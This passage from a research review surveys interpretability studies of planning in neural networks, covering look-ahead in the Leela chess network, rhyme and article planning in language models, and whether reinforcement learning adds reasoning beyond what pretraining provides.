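However, the mechanism depends on the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, and when the line ended in checkmate. A different head mattered more in some longer lines without a checkmate. No single head had a strong effect in three-move puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere. This resembles the bundle of separately learned habits described earlier, although each habit seems to work at several distances into the future. Cruz says the results can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

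### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

Both chess studies concentrated on puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at the ones it gets wrong. They used a method called the logit lens, which converts the network's intermediate result after each layer into move probabilities, leaving out what the later layers would have added. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move was the most probable after some earlier layer but not in the final output. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same standards of difficulty.

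Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability of more than 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could handle the rest of the line. About 46% of the puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those take at most two of the player's own turns. The right line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of all the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead of the right one. Leela's separate output for estimating who will win rated the position after the right move above the position after Leela's chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles.

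Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these positions and found that look-ahead still worked. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Blocking the link in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The right move usually disappeared very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, it was still the preferred move just before the last layer's perceptron.

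The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. To measure it, they scored positions for features such as the safety of the player's king and the threats from the opponent. A layer's preference for a feature *c* is the average change that its moves would bring,

Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)],

where π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*. For example, suppose a quiet move would raise king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice would lower it by 40. A layer that gives the quiet move 70% and the sacrifice 30% has a preference of 2. If the next layer moves to 90% and 10%, its preference is 14. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attack and the late layers shifted towards safety.

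They then added a steering vector, calculated from ordinary positions rather than puzzles, that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. Adding it in the second-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same vector led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had missed before and fail 129 it had solved, while random vectors had much less effect.

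This is strong evidence that safe-play preferences affect the outcome, but it doesn't prove that the network had already found the solution to every recovered puzzle. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network should solve more of them anyway. With the steering vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Boldness could explain some of the earlier successes too, since 76.9% of the right moves in forgotten puzzles give check and the middle layers favour attack. Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested the effect of blocking the layer-12 link in forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead at work and the second-last layer preferred the right move. This removed the right move from the top in 29.9% of them. Look-ahead through that link was therefore decisive in a substantial minority of these cases, and other links may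 have supported the rest.

They also checked whether Leela's training had rewarded safe moves in such positions. Leela learned to imitate the choices of a search program, so they ran that program on the forgotten puzzles. It devoted an average of 93.1% of its search to the right move, which means that training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. Leela seems instead to have carried over a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games. The last layer still improves play overall. In a tournament between layers, the second-last layer's choices earned a rating of 1,670, while the final output earned 2,268.

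*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in BT4, another Leela network. In one position White could give checkmate immediately, but BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Deleting the feature for one of White's pawns raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to an overemphasis on defence. This is a single example, but Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, so the problem isn't confined to one network.

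A planning mechanism can be present, work correctly and influence the output without deciding it. Leela can look ahead, but it still fails to play short checkmates in thousands of positions, often when it is able to find them. Researchers therefore can't assume that Leela will play a checkmate because it looks ahead, or that it couldn't find the checkmate because it played another move.

### What the two networks have in common

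| | Sokoban network | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Keeps a memory from one move to the next | Transformer that starts afresh with each position |
| Training | Rewards for solving levels | Imitation of a search program |
| Where it represents a future move | Mainly on the square a box will leave | Mainly on the square where a piece will land |
| How far ahead | Whole routes for several boxes, more complete with extra time | Clear for the third move, faint by the seventh |
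| Choice between alternatives | The stronger route suppresses the weaker | Different lines compete, and a preference for safety can override the best one |

In both networks, information about a later move affects an earlier one, which matches the backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's definition. The Sokoban network also meets their other condition, because the stored route stays in its memory and causes the later pushes. Leela meets that condition only indirectly. It keeps nothing between positions, so it has to find the rook's move to h4 again when it is time to play it.

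Both networks also store information about future moves at particular squares of the board, but this similarity may come from their designs rather than from convergence. Each design has a separate place for every square, and Leela's final step scores a move using only the move's starting and ending squares. Lin and colleagues found that the activity relevant to a move is concentrated on those two squares in BT4's later layers, and they link this to the design of the final step. A network that received the board as one undivided list might plan equally well but store its plans differently.

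These papers cover few distinct networks. All three Sokoban studies examined DRCs, and three of the four chess studies examined the same Leela network. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban-playing network of a different design and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

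Both games also put unusually strong pressure on a network to plan, because the rules never change, the whole board is visible, and one careless move can lose the game. Leela's training added to this pressure by having the network predict what a search would recommend. The Sokoban network had no search results to copy, so it is better evidence that planning can arise without them.

Language models don't always search deeply when they play board games. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined the written reasoning of language models playing four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people do, and once the researchers controlled for the number of alternatives a model considered, its search depth explained none of the remaining differences in performance. These results don't rule out hidden look-ahead, because written reasoning may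 not reveal all of a model's planning.

The game studies show that a network can learn to plan without anyone building a planner into it, so neural networks aren't limited to storing reactions to familiar positions. The studies don't show that capable networks generally learn to plan. To test that, researchers would have to train several network designs on the same games, vary how much each game rewards looking ahead, and see which networks develop plans that change their moves.

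## How to find a plan inside a language model

Most studies of planning in language models use small cases in which a later word clearly constrains the words before it, such as the rhyme at the end of a couplet or a noun that determines whether "a" or "an" comes before it. Researchers use these cases because a language model has no board where they can look for planned moves, and its next token can be any of more than 100,000.

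### A predictable word may not be a planned one

Counting 0, 2, 4, 6 by rote is predictable without being planned, and Hanna and Ameisen had the same difficulty telling predictable output from planned output in real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. They then trained probes to predict the animal from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. For Llama-3-8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect, in every layer but the first.

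To find out whether the models used this information, they replaced the activity at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with activity from another story that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to the other story's animal, and most kept the original one. The sentences themselves suggest why. One of them introduced "a small, curious fox", and since many animals are small and curious, nothing before "fox" required the model to have chosen it. (Earlier tokens in the prompt may also have held the choice, and the researchers left those alone.)

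### Rabbit or habit

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

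*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the experiment tests the two halves of a plan separately. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features to test for forward planning, the line ended in other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. When they added a feature for "green" instead, the line could end in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

The researchers tested for backward planning by looking at the words between the line break and the rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison "like a starving", which suits a rabbit but not a habit. The features at the line break had therefore influenced the whole line, not just its last word.

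Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outsiders can't inspect. Changing a network's activity may also alter its wording for many reasons besides planning. Researchers can establish backward planning only if the new words make the new ending easier to reach, and a few examples aren't enough to tell whether they usually do.

### How a model gets to "an accountant"

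Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of openly available models. In their simplest test, the model continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of the 458 sentences, 353 needed "a" next, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore reported recall, which is how often the model produced a given word when that word was needed. A second test used arithmetic problems about animals. If there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, the model should write "there is 1", but if only 2 went away, it should write "there are 3".

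| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Always writes "a" | Fails |
| 4 billion | Intermediate | Just below chance |
| 8 billion | Intermediate, higher than 4 billion | Perfect |
| 14 billion | Over 80% | Perfect |

All five models did well on the more common forms, "a" and "are". The small models could also do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their failures didn't come from not knowing the answer.

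The researchers used transcoders to see how the larger models chose the article. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates one of the model's perceptrons using a very large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, so people can label many of them. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These activated other features that raised the probability of "an".

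Deleting the noun's features made models worse at writing "an". Where models had got "an" wrong, multiplying those features by five made it much more likely, but boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. Boosting the noun's features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they had the connection from noun to article even though they often failed to use it. When these models got "an" wrong, far fewer of the noun's features were active than when they got it right.

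One possible explanation of these results that doesn't involve planning is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun's features while holding the others fixed, which isolates the noun features' direct effect. Deleting the noun's features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through other features.

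The second possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. The paper's answer is that the same pattern appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is hard to see as a single word. That is reasonable for the sums, but the model could still be treating an article and its noun as one word. Even if both cases involve planning, the model is planning only as far as the word after next.

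The results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, recall of "la" never passed 60%, and the researchers found few planning features. In Chinese, a counted noun needs a measure word, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the best.

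### Rhymes that the model looks up late

Couplets allow a longer plan, since a whole line comes before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and at least a matching vowel about 80% of the time. In most cases, the ending seemed to have little influence on how the model began the second line. As the line neared its end, features that signal this made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme.

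At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a decent rate given that it normally rhymes only 60% of the time. This meets their definition of forward planning.

The test for backward planning used the original second line and the one written under steering, each with its last word removed. The steered model completed both, and was equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words did not make the new rhyme more likely.

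They did find hints of shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active just before a set phrase such as "in the night". When they boosted such features while models continued ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced the whole phrase, and larger models did so more often. Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit the word.

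### Why others find planning everywhere

Maar and colleagues reached a much more sweeping conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and called planning universal. For each of ten rhyme sounds they collected first lines and averaged the model's activity at the end of them. To steer a model from *-ing* to *-ight*, for example, they used the vector

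*v* = 1.5 × (average for *-ight* − average for *-ing*),

and added it at a single token. In one couplet the first line ends in "wing", and Gemma-2-9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one.

The test for backward planning was to delete the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might write "trick". If the model's word rhymes with the deleted first line more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have been leading up to that rhyme. All 23 models showed this effect, and lines steered toward a new rhyme led up to it nearly as well.

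The rhymes could come from shared subject matter rather than planning. A first line that ends in "light" may be about dawn, and a second line about dawn is likely to suggest "night" or "bright" anyway. The steered lines are better evidence of planning because they follow first lines written for other rhymes. But the steering vector is computed from average activity, so it could include some of the subject matter as well as the sound.

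*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports no planning when Gemma-2-2B completes the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the features that promote "habit" influenced the output only at the last word. Other features responded to sounds and to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and together these seem to have produced "habit" at that point.

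These verdicts conflict much less once we compare what each test demands.

| What has to happen in a couplet | Where it does |
|---|---|
| Changing the first line's last word, as the model represents it, changes the rhyme | Nearly all models tested, though weakly in the smallest |
| The second line alone suggests the rhyme more often than chance | All 23 models in the largest comparison |
| Changing only the activity at the line break changes the rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B |
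| Words written for a new rhyme make it easier to reach | No clear sign in Qwen-3 up to 14 billion parameters |
| Suppressing a feature for one specific later word changes the next word at once, changes the words in between and removes the later word | Not in Gemma-2-2B's carrot couplet |

The last two requirements are the strictest. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* requires a feature for a particular word, so a model that has selected the sound *-ight* but not a word such as "light" or "night" would not count as planning. Maar and colleagues found that models are much worse at planning for a specific word than for a sound. When they tried to steer a line towards "light" or "night", the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They tested this on only one first line, but the result suggests that most of the plans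 they found elsewhere were for a sound.

The two tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a faint hint of the rhyme in the second could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where its rhyme could easily outweigh that hint. Both studies included Qwen-3 models, and both results can be true of the same model if the coming rhyme slightly affects the wording of its second lines. That would justify saying that rhymes generally influence the words before them, but not that models generally choose an ending and then write towards it, as Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit". Running both tests on the same lines would help to establish how strong the influence is.

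### Where the model keeps the rhyme

The position at which researchers intervene matters. Every model has to use the last word of the first line to rhyme with it, so changing the representation of that word will change the rhyme even if the model never plans. In the early layers, this change is little different from editing the prompt. A model that ignored the rhyme until it chose the last word of the second line would still pass this test.

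The line break, by contrast, is the same token in every couplet, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from the model's own processing. *Where's the Plan?* compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In one example, the first line ended in "fright", and the researchers replaced the model's activity at one position with activity from a line ending in "fear". The replacement had worked if the second line then ended in a word such as "appear".

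At the last word, replacing the activity in all layers worked 76% of the time in Qwen3-32B, 75% in Llama-3.1-70B and 85% in Gemma-3-27B. At the line break, it worked 1%, 2% and 67% of the time, respectively. None of the other 11 models scored above 7% there. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap is too wide for the small sample to explain. In Gemma-3-27B, the last word stopped mattering at around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break began to matter, and five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break.

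In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe could predict the rhyming word better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. But only one of these models used the information at the line break, so anyone relying on probes alone would have wrongly concluded that all three store a plan there.

Size doesn't explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma-2-9B from that position, but steering there had no effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-70B. Tokenization may play some part, since Gemma's tokenizer gives the line break its own token while others merge it with the comma before it. But the smaller Gemma-3 models use the same tokenizer and don't store a usable rhyme there. Something else about the models' design or training must matter, and nobody has identified it.

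A model that doesn't use the line break could still plan by attending to the first line's last word throughout the second line. Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to either the line break or the first line's last word, and rhymed much worse only when they blocked both. The line break is therefore a good place to look for a plan, but finding nothing there doesn't prove that a model has none.

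### One planning ability or several

Tests on tasks other than rhyming help show whether models have a general planning ability. Maar and colleagues also asked all 23 models questions whose answers took different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". They steered each model towards the other answer before it began to reply. This changed the noun in some cases, and it shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in the expected direction in every model.

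This is a looser standard than the one Hanna and Ameisen used, because a model can meet it by shifting towards "an" even if it still chooses "an" too rarely. The test also used questions that small models could usually answer, and every prompt contained an example of each article. Models with a billion parameters may therefore plan articles under these conditions, even though Qwen-3's smallest models always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test.

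Steering might also have changed the article directly, without changing any planned noun. Maar and colleagues checked for a similar problem with sums whose answer was 1 or 3. In one question about keys, steering made Gemma-3-27B write "is" 93% of the time and the wrong answer "1" 58% of the time. When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never went on to write "1", so steering must have changed the answer itself in that question. Across all the test questions, though, steering turned 3 into 1 only 9% of the time and never turned 1 into 3.

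In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the words that depend on it. In four examples, copying only these heads' activity from a steered run into an ordinary one reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect. The same heads contribute little when the model answers questions, where a different head appears to matter most. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found no single circuit for planning. They suggest that a model learns to plan separately for each task, starting with the tasks where planning most reduces its errors in training.

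*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examined planning in 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which programmers write as element 1 because they count from 0. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, which left out the instruction to sort by the second element. In other tasks the model improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

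These results fit the view that planning consists of several separately learned mechanisms, much as different attention heads in Leela handle different kinds of chess position. The mechanisms share a common form, in which a representation of a later word activates features that promote the words needed before it. Models from several families may have developed this form independently, but they also learned from similar text, and all of them had to learn that English requires "an" before "accountant".

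### How many steps ahead a model can plan

Preparing for a rhyme or a noun takes one step of planning, but finding a path can take many. In 2024 Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan tested whether ordinary next-token training could teach a transformer to find a path on a star graph, which has several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. Suppose one branch runs from the centre through A and B to C, and another through D and E to F. The model receives all the links in a jumbled order and has to write the path from the centre to F.

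Only the first station is hard to predict, because once the path reaches D, it can continue in only one way. During training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can learn to predict every later station by following the links. Predicting those stations doesn't teach it how to choose a branch. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports that Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers completely failed to learn to plan.

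Hanna and Ameisen think language models may plan so little because they are trained to continue existing text rather than their own output. A model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is given the correct "an" from the training text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model does continue from its own words, may put more pressure on it to plan.

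Xu and colleagues asked the models to name only the first station on the correct branch, without writing out any reasoning. A model can solve the problem by working backwards from F to E to D, and each extra station on a branch adds one more step. They trained each model on branches of a single length. They counted the model as able to plan at that length if it did clearly better than guessing with at least one of the five branch counts they tried, which is a generous standard.

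| Model | Longest branch solved | How the model learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 3 | Trained from scratch |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | Fine-tuned |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 | Fine-tuned |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | Examples in the prompt |

An enormous increase in model size added only a few extra steps, but it helped much more with the number of branches. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved graphs with ten branches of three stations (31 stations including the centre), while none of the fine-tuned models could learn graphs with two branches of six (13 stations).

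Discovering the method seems to be harder than carrying it out. Models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight stations never did better than guessing, but the best of the models trained on shorter branches beat guessing at eight. On longer branches, 95% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's errors were stations on the correct branch but too far from the centre, so it had apparently worked backwards and stopped too soon. Models trained to write out each step learned to solve branches of twenty stations after only 20 weight updates.

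The figure for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, is a minimum because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for it, and in the other models fine-tuning always did at least as well as examples in the prompt. Later models could also exceed this figure.

Training on a single length makes the task unusually hard to learn, because the training doesn't reward a method that works only on shorter branches. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of easy and hard searches, and the models learned to look at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly, so a transformer's design doesn't prevent it from searching that far. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, so pretraining could teach deep search in the same way. It doesn't seem to have done so yet for problems like these. Without fine-tuning or examples, the language models that Xu and colleagues tested could handle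 branches of only three to five stations.

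## How to separate reasoning learned in pretraining from reasoning added later

Twenty weight updates seem too few for Xu and colleagues' models to have learned their step-by-step method from scratch. The models may have already learned it in pretraining and needed only a little more training to start using it.

If reasoning is a regularity of text, any base model trained on enough human writing should already be able to reason, and reinforcement learning should mainly make it do so more reliably. If reinforcement learning instead builds reasoning that the base model lacked, what a model learns depends more on what its developers chose to reward.

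Reasoning learned in pretraining is hard to separate from reasoning added later because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model itself produces. In a common version, the model attempts each problem eight times, and training shifts it towards the attempts that did better than average on that problem. If all eight fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. An ability therefore has to appear at least once, even if only by luck, before training can strengthen it. Much of the dispute is about how rare an ability must be in a base model's attempts before we should say the model lacks it.

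### Tracing answers to training documents

Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They searched a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. Their method estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training, so they didn't have to retrain the model without that document.

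For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical questions, the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer, and the same ones tended to matter for many questions of one type. For example, a page that shows how to calculate the slope of a line could help with every question about slopes. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedural knowledge, meaning ways of getting to an answer, often from worked formulas or code.

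This is good evidence that models learn more than stored answers in pretraining, at least in simple mathematics. It doesn't show whether the model carries out the procedure described in the training text or a different one it learned from that text.

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a similar view of what base models can do in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that models extrapolate from their training data in the direction the prompt suggests, and that this falls short of advanced reasoning. For example, given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a capable base model follows the pattern of adding one to each sum and answers 12, although 11 must be a much more common continuation of "8 + 3 =" in its training text. To show the limits of this ability, they cite puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 36% of the ordinary puzzles, but almost none when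 researchers replaced the usual words with unrelated ones.

### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

A base model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts looks as if it can't solve it. But if it has a 2% chance each time, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁵⁶ = 0.994.

Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it for one problem, researchers collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

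pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. With four attempts of which one is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The average over all the problems is the model's score.

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, it should raise pass@1, but the base model should catch up as *k* grows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

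| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what the trained model can solve, and that training narrows the range of problems it can solve within that limit. The table shows this narrowing only after longer training. Short training seems to leave the range about the same. When Yue and colleagues compared six versions of reinforcement learning on Omni-MATH, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model.

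Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, so some successes will be lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would solve about 19 of the 30 problems. Yue and colleagues list 23 that the base model solved and 19 that the trained model solved.

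To test whether lucky guesses explained the result, the researchers removed 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The base model still caught up with the trained model on the other 18. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. Programming gives better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the starting model also caught up there. In one list of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it had started from solved 19 of those.

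Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's reasoning already lies within what the base model would write. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the average token of a text is under a model. By this measure, the trained model's solutions were among the more probable ones for the base model. But the test used only two problems, and one improbable but decisive step may barely change an average. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

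### Training that extends what a model can solve

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training led to solutions absent from the base model's attempts. It also describes experiments in which the result depended on the earlier fine-tuning. Models that had learned the basic skills separately combined them in new ways during reinforcement learning, but models that had learned from complete solutions did not.

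An apparently new method may still have been in the base model's training text all along, unless the researchers did the pretraining themselves.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a transformer from scratch on puzzles in which rules shrink a string of letters to a single letter. Suppose the rules turn "dff" into "b", "ae" into "c", and "bc" into "a". The string "dffae" then becomes "bae", "bc" and finally "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these and their reverses. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for ending on the right letter within 256 tokens, without checking the steps in between. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded that limit.

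The base model failed all 32 of the hardest problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts of a kind that pretraining had never included, such as going directly from "bae" to "a" or from "dffae" to "bc". Shortcuts like the first began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps at about 12,500, so a shorter experiment could have missed them.

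A second model, which learned only by imitating its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with failures. Suppose that *n* out of *G* attempts at a problem succeed, and that a certain step appears in *k*₁ of the successes and *k*₂ of the failures. Reinforcement learning encourages the step if

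*k*₁ / *n* − *k*₂ / (*G* − *n*)

is positive and discourages it if the result is negative. If four attempts out of eight succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and three failures, the result is 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5, so the step becomes rarer. Imitation ignores the failures and copies the one success, invalid step included.

This experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that pretraining never demonstrated. It is weaker evidence that training makes new problems solvable in principle, because the hard problems were hard only under the token limit. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved them one step at a time. Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data and found that shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had organised the single steps into sequences that reinforcement learning could compress. They report a similar result for a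 released model, Qwen3-4B, which learned shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts beforehand.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and post-training in language models that play chess. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. This last step raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 barely changed in the larger models, which fits Yue and colleagues' results.

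On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also strengthened wrong moves and raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. Shen and colleagues call raising these correct moves "tail discovery". It may not be much of a discovery if the model is judged on repeated attempts, since a move with a 4% probability would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. None of the 32 hardest letter puzzles was solved in 1,024 attempts, which is a much stricter standard.

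Shen and colleagues also found that a model's score after reinforcement learning was largely predictable from its pretraining. Over the range they studied, the score followed

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × log₁₀(*C* / *C*₀),

where *L* is the model's error in predicting human games after pretraining, *N* its number of parameters, *T* the number of tokens it had seen, *C* the computation spent on reinforcement learning and *C*₀ a fixed reference amount. The rank correlation between *L* and the later score reached 0.99. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, so reinforcement learning tended to widen the differences between base models instead of removing them. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern across 14 stages of pretraining.

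How much reinforcement learning adds depends partly on what pretraining already covered. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped most when the base model had seen a limited number of fairly hard problems. In that case, it raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It added less when pretraining had covered such material more fully. This could explain why some results conflict, since a base model already trained on a great deal of mathematics would have little left to gain on an ordinary mathematics benchmark.

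Training on more ordinary text also doesn't seem to help once reinforcement learning has begun. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) added a small amount of pretraining text to that stage. The models became better at predicting text in all eight set-ups, but in most comparisons they solved fewer problems, both on average and over repeated attempts.

### A direction that triggers backtracking in only one of two models

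Pass@*k* compares what models write. Researchers can also look inside a base model for parts of a behaviour that it doesn't yet show.

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means that they drop one approach and try another, typically after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning it. They proceeded as follows:

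1. Have the reasoning model answer 300 questions, and have GPT-4o mark the places where it backtracked.
2. Run the base model on the same text and record its internal activity in layer 10.
3. Take the average activity about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, and subtract the average activity over the text as a whole. The result is a steering vector.
4. Add the vector to each model's activity while it writes, and count how often it writes "wait" or "hmm".

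The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack much more often, and it worked about as well as one taken from the reasoning model. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new use, but they don't know what it represents. It doesn't directly promote the word "Wait", and it is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, so it is probably only one of several triggers for backtracking. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but the vector had a much stronger effect.

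The researchers took the vector from text written entirely by the reasoning model, so the base model was reading passages that already led up to a change of approach. A model may recognise a faltering argument more easily in another model's text than in its own. The result shows that the base model has a relevant representation, but not that it could find its own mistakes if prompted to look.

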